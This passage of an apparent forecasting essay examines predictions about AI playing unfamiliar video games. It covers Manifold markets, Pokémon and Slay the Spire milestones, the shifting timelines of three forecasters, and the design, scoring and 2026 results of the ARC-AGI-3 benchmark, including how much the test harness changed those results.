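SIMA 2 also features in arguments about a larger Manifold market set up by the writer Scott Alexander, *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer games*. The market requires an AI to succeed at more than half of a wide variety of games, such as shooters, strategy games and flight simulators. Its programmers get days, not months, to connect it to each game. Without practising, the AI must play at least as well as an amateur who has not practised either, and it must improve at least about a tenth as fast as the amateur does.

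Random selection makes this a much better test of breadth than a market that accepts any one genre. The Manifold market fell from 65% in January 2025, according to an earlier copy of the page, to 47% in April 2026. As with the smaller market, the passing of time can explain the fall. If the chance of success were the same each month, 65% would have dropped to about 45% with a deadline at the start of 2028, or about 51% with a deadline at the end.

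Traders on Manifold disagreed about what the rules allow. Some wanted the AI to play in real time, which would make shooters very hard for a slow language model. Others asked whether the harness could supply a list of enemy positions or even aim the gun. One trader suspected that about half of the games on Steam are visual novels with little gameplay, so an AI might pass by handling those alone. Three Claude agents put the probability at 30–40% in a joint comment, citing SIMA 2's weaknesses in long tasks and precise movements, and the difficulty of reacting fast enough.

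Togelius and his colleagues propose a stricter test than Alexander's. A model would have to win the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them, in roughly the time a person would need, according to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Alexander's test only requires an AI to play unfamiliar games as well as a beginner. However, a language model's training data may include guides to many of the top 100 games.

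### Pokémon and Slay the Spire 2

In January 2026, Cotra gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. For the forecast to come true, the AI must do this without special training for the game, and with no more help from its harness than in Anthropic's own Pokémon experiment.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours, which is close to what a ten-year-old would need, according to Planned Obsolescence. Cotra counted the forecast milestone as reached more than four months early. But the forecast did not exclude models that had read Pokémon guides.

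Cotra thinks the fairest way to compare a person with an AI is by the compute each uses to reach the same level of play. She estimates that a child's brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, while a leading model needs perhaps $4\times10^{11}$ for each token. On these figures, 50 hours of a child's play uses as much compute as about 450 million tokens. Like DeepMind's comparison of AdA with human players, this one leaves out what the players had learned before the game.

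She gave a 20% chance to her harder forecast, which concerned *Slay the Spire 2*, a card-based strategy game that was not yet out in January. The original version in Planned Obsolescence required a win rate comparable to a top player's, with a generic harness, no special training and some time to learn the game. The AI could not have trained on guides to it. By August, the standard in Planned Obsolescence was a win rate comparable to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice, which is probably easier to match.

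No AI had reached either standard by 13 August. In one project, agents won 6 of 10 games at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one, even with a harness made for the game. The contrast with Pokémon fits the idea that unfamiliar games are harder for language models, but the milestones also used different human standards, one a ten-year-old and the other a top player.

### Where the three forecasters stood by late 2026

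The three participants in the 2023 dialogue revisited their forecasts around the start of 2025, in comments preserved on Habryka's page. Erdil moved from 40 years to 30 and mentioned the growth of AI companies' revenue. Cotra's timelines became substantially shorter, mainly because AI agents were improving almost twice as fast as she had expected at tasks that take a few hours. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027. None of them cited progress on unfamiliar games.

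Kokotajlo later moved his dates in both directions. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75%. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works, also forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In spring 2026, he moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028.

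By November, Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He said this in a discussion with Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, which Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo put the chance of AI more capable than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. His original median for the 2023 question, which covered only remote jobs, was in the 2060s, so his timelines had become much shorter.

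In January 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year. In August she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, but she did not think this should automatically raise her estimates for such extreme outcomes. The milestones were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI to reach.

Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam by 2027, according to Patel. This need not conflict with what he said in 2023, even though he now expects impressive game play 13 years before full automation. "Beat any game" sets no limit on practice and does not require the genre to be new, so an AI could meet that description after long training on similar games, without the fast transfer that would have changed his mind.

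The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the discussion, holds a view between those of the sceptics and Kokotajlo. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he says that models' missing learning abilities limit their usefulness at work, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. Both could be true if, as Kokotajlo expects, AI automates research first and weaknesses such as the need for too much data disappear quickly afterwards. In that case, forecasters who wait for an agent to master an unfamiliar game genre within an hour may not see it until research has already accelerated.

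## Hand-made games with unknown rules

In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil said that seeing an AI quickly learn an unfamiliar genre of game would change his mind, but forecasters had no standard test of this ability. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to such a test than most benchmarks. It has 135 puzzle games, all designed by people, and gives no instructions, so the agent has to learn what its actions do and how to win by playing. The best score rose from below 1% in March to almost 100% in September, partly because the harness changed.

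### The games and the people who tested them

In the games described in the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so a slow model is at no disadvantage. The first level of each game is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. The designers relied only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and other agents. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

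About ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, which means only that at least one person solved each game. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. In one game all ten players finished, but in another only 2 of 14 did.

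### Why the designers did not use a generator

The technical report describes a problem that procedural generation would make worse, though it does not discuss procedural generation by name. A developer can have a language model write tasks that resemble a benchmark's, solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the successful solutions. Repeating this can produce millions of practice tasks. If the private test tasks come from the same distribution as the public ones, a model with that much practice hardly needs to adapt to anything new. A published generator would make this easier because it would supply the tasks.

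The foundation believes that this happened, deliberately or not, to Chollet's original puzzles (now called ARC-AGI-1) and their 2025 successor, ARC-AGI-2. It cites a test in which Gemini 3 correctly treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colour code. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles in training. Because the puzzles have been public for years, it is weaker evidence that anyone trained the model on millions of imitations.

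For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones, as well as harder. By contrast, practice on a generator's training levels is ideal preparation for its held-out levels. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition.

The designers also checked that the games differed from one another by asking whether one program could solve two games and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs a 200-line program but one 200-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. Two mazes from the same generator would fail this check because one wall-following program solves both. The designers also avoided games with a single mechanism that only grows in size or difficulty, which is how many generators make levels harder.

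Designing games by hand has disadvantages. If a model's scores on the 55 semi-private games have a standard deviation of 40 points, its average score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the foundation cannot reduce this by generating more games. Leaked games are also expensive to replace. Even if the individual games stay secret, every developer knows that they use a coloured grid, turns and levels of increasing difficulty, so developers can still write their own generators of similar games, which the *ARC-AGI-3* report calls "domain-specific overfitting".

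### Squared efficiency

ARC-AGI-3 measures how few actions an agent needs on its first encounter with a game. In the version used at launch, the score for a completed level was

$$S=\min\left(1,\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is the number a human player needed. An agent that needs as many actions as the human scores 100%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Reasoning between moves does not count as an action. Later levels count for more, and a level the agent does not complete scores zero. In a game with five levels, an agent that completes only the first three, each in as many actions as the human, scores $(1+2+3)/15$ = 40%.

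The human action count originally came from the second-best player on each level. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap for a level from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level no longer rules out a perfect total. The changes added only about half a point to scores. Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human count, so a completed level earns at least 4% and no agent can use ten times as many actions as the human.

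Squaring makes steady progress look sudden. Suppose five successive models can finish every level, and each needs half as many actions as the one before. The first needs 16 times as many actions as a human, and the last needs the same number as a human. Without the cut-off, they would score 0.4%, 1.6%, 6%, 25% and 100%. The first three scores are close to zero, even though each model improves on the previous one by the same factor.

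Having to play the levels in order has a similar effect. An agent must finish one level to reach the next, so the chances of finishing each level multiply, as in the earlier ten-step task. An agent that plays as efficiently as a human but has a 30% chance of getting through each of five levels scores 4% on average. With a 60% chance it averages 19%, and with a 90% chance it averages 69%.

### From March to December 2026

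The table shows the main results. The standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal software, and the provider adapter uses the model company's system for managing memory.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| 1 May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
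| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| 29 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's settings | Public | 38.3% |
| 21 August | Claude Opus 5 | NVIDIA's AVO | Public | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
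| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

The record scores of 0.5%, 7.8%, 30.2% and 99.9% resemble the example of halving actions partly by accident. Because of the cut-off, the early models scored low mainly by finishing hardly any levels, rather than by finishing them slowly. The squaring also explains only part of the jump. If an agent were equally efficient on every level, its efficiency would be the square root of its score. That efficiency would have risen from 7% in March to 79% in September under the standard harness, which is still a very large change.

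Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% in November. Many smaller models remained far behind. Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on the games, while Grok 4.7 scored 61.4% on the puzzles and 10.05% on the games. A forecaster using the puzzle scores to predict the game scores would have ranked these two models in the wrong order.

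*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results of that year's competition, which ARC Prize announced on 4 December. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, using software that anyone can run offline. The same group won a trial competition in the summer of 2025 with 12.58% on three hidden games, but the games and rules differed, so the two scores are only roughly comparable. The 2026 result shows that high scores on hidden games no longer depend on access to a leading company's model.

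### What the harness changes

ARC Prize originally wanted to test models with almost no supporting software, on the grounds that a future general AI would not need special help with each new task. It also had evidence that such software, called a harness, could help much more on some games than on others. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model search its record of past moves by writing Python code. On a variant of one game, TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% either way.

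The *ARC-AGI-3* report presents this as evidence that a harness built for familiar games does not help on unfamiliar ones. However, it also says that researchers built such harnesses around three other games, when they could not see the rest of the public set. If so, TR87 and BP35 were equally new to the Duke team, and the comparison shows that a harness can make an enormous difference to one new game and none to another. BP35 may be harder, since only 2 of 14 people finished it.

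In July 2026, OpenAI argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the standard harness had handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. It also discarded the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most about 42 pictures of the 4,096-cell grid.

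OpenAI switched on two settings it already used in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on these games.

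The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. But OpenAI tested its model on the easier public games, while Opus 5's official score comes from the semi-private ones. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the comparison does not establish which model was better.

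Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. According to The Decoder, he considers general settings fair if the company did not develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and offers them to all its customers. He acknowledged that companies would then use different settings, but found this acceptable if they reported the settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores. Astra scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,098 with the standard harness, which now let a model carry forward notes of its choice. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $18,817 with the provider adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning and uses compaction.

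Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". If the model has little private reasoning to keep at that setting, most of the benefit presumably comes from a better record of the game. Constantin also criticises the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores come from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%.

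A program can score highly on the public games without generalising. The foundation itself published one that scores 100% by replaying human moves. NVIDIA (2026) connected its coding agent AVO to Claude Opus 5, and the system completed all 183 public levels with a score of 100%. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor program that steps in when progress stalls. NVIDIA describes the result as a rise from a 30% baseline, but that figure matches Opus 5's official score on the harder games, so the comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports nearly the same score for Opus 5 with only basic file and programming tools, which makes it less likely that AVO's success depended on a design specific to these games.

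### New skill, preparation or better test conditions

The scores can be used to roughly separate the model's contribution from the harness's. With the standard harness, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra added 55 points, and switching Astra to the adapter added another 37. The contributions can also be estimated by changing the harness first. OpenAI's two settings, which do much the same as the adapter, brought Sol to 38.3% on the easier public games, more than 60 points below Astra's 99.9% on the harder ones. Poor test conditions therefore held earlier scores down, but the change of model accounts for well over half of the rise.

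A result from May also suggests that better conditions would not have been enough for earlier models to score well. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists a general-purpose harness with memory and programming tools that scored only 5.2% on the public games.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines replays of 160 runs by the earlier models. The models often noticed what an action did but could not work out a general rule from it. They also mistook new games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Sokoban and CoinRun, and wasted moves following rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus 4.7 completed the first level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, and it never recovered from its mistake. Completing one level was therefore weak evidence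 that a model understood the game.

Later models seem to have overcome much of this. According to ARC Prize, Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Relying mainly on trial and error would have taken many more. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the private games were new to the model, so the results are strong evidence that it can learn new rules within this format.

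Improvement on ARC-AGI-3 is weaker evidence about other formats, because developers may have prepared their models for this kind of game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 had become public, and could have trained it on similar puzzles without access to the private ones. Developers of earlier models also had some opportunity to prepare, since three trial games came out in July 2025. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's improvement.

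Results from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning, suggest such preparation. Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. On a Witness puzzle with common mechanisms, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on the genre, but the results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. A single game is also weak evidence, and these tests came before Astra.

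The scores would still be informative if developers had prepared their models for the format. A model that practises on thousands of similar games may learn to explore and test its guesses, as AdA did in XLand, and still have to discover each new game's rules. But success in September would then show less developer-aware generalisation than the same success in March, because by September developers knew what kind of game to expect. GPT-6 Astra also made the breakthrough in Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which models had gained little from practice in July. The game is very different from ARC-AGI-3, so preparation for coloured grids is unlikely to explain all of Astra's improvement.

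### The forecasts and the outcome

Few people made forecasts at the launch that were precise enough to check. The technical report described ARC-AGI-3 as the only benchmark of its kind that AI had not yet mastered, but gave no estimate of how long this would last. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with the foundation's other co-founder, Mike Knoop, mentions plans for a new version every year up to the fifth. If the organisers expected each version to challenge the best models for about a year, ARC-AGI-3 fell well short, since Astra reached 99.9% a little more than five months after the launch.

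*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from the month of the launch, judged that neither larger models nor new mechanisms would be enough alone. It favoured combining learned knowledge, explicit building blocks and efficient search. Astra's rule-like descriptions of games fit this view, but the forecast is hard to score because OpenAI's models may combine larger scale and new mechanisms in any proportion.

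The foundation correctly predicted that the most general ideas from independent harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems, as step-by-step reasoning had. For example, the central idea of the Duke harness was long-term memory of the game, and by September ARC Prize was testing models with their makers' own memory systems.

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, the blogger Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the trend on the chart continued, AI would master the benchmark by the end of the year. He offered this half-jokingly, as the kind of extrapolation AI enthusiasts like to make. He also thought that reaching 50% now depended on better supporting software rather than a more intelligent model. If anything, his date was too late. He was only partly right about the software, since Astra passed 50% with the standard harness.

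The extrapolation depends heavily on the type of curve used. Suppose a forecaster on 9 July had only that day's score and the 0.43% that GPT-5.5 scored on 1 May. A straight line through the two reaches 100% in late 2028. An exponential curve reaches it around 8 September 2026, within a week of Astra's result. A logistic curve reaches 90% in late October. It predicts 48% for early September, when the best score with the standard harness was 62.7%, and 94% for 9 November, when the best was 81.2%.

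The exponential curve's success was largely luck. It passes through scores from the standard harness, but the result it matched came from the provider adapter. With the standard harness, Astra scored 37 points below the curve's prediction. The logistic curve was more accurate when all the scores came from the same harness, but the forecaster could not have known from two data points which curve to choose.

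A forecaster who correctly predicted how capable the models would be still could not have answered a question about their scores unless it specified a harness. If someone had asked in July whether a general-purpose model would score 90% on the semi-private games by early December, the answer would have been yes with the provider adapter but no with the standard harness, where the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 81.2%.
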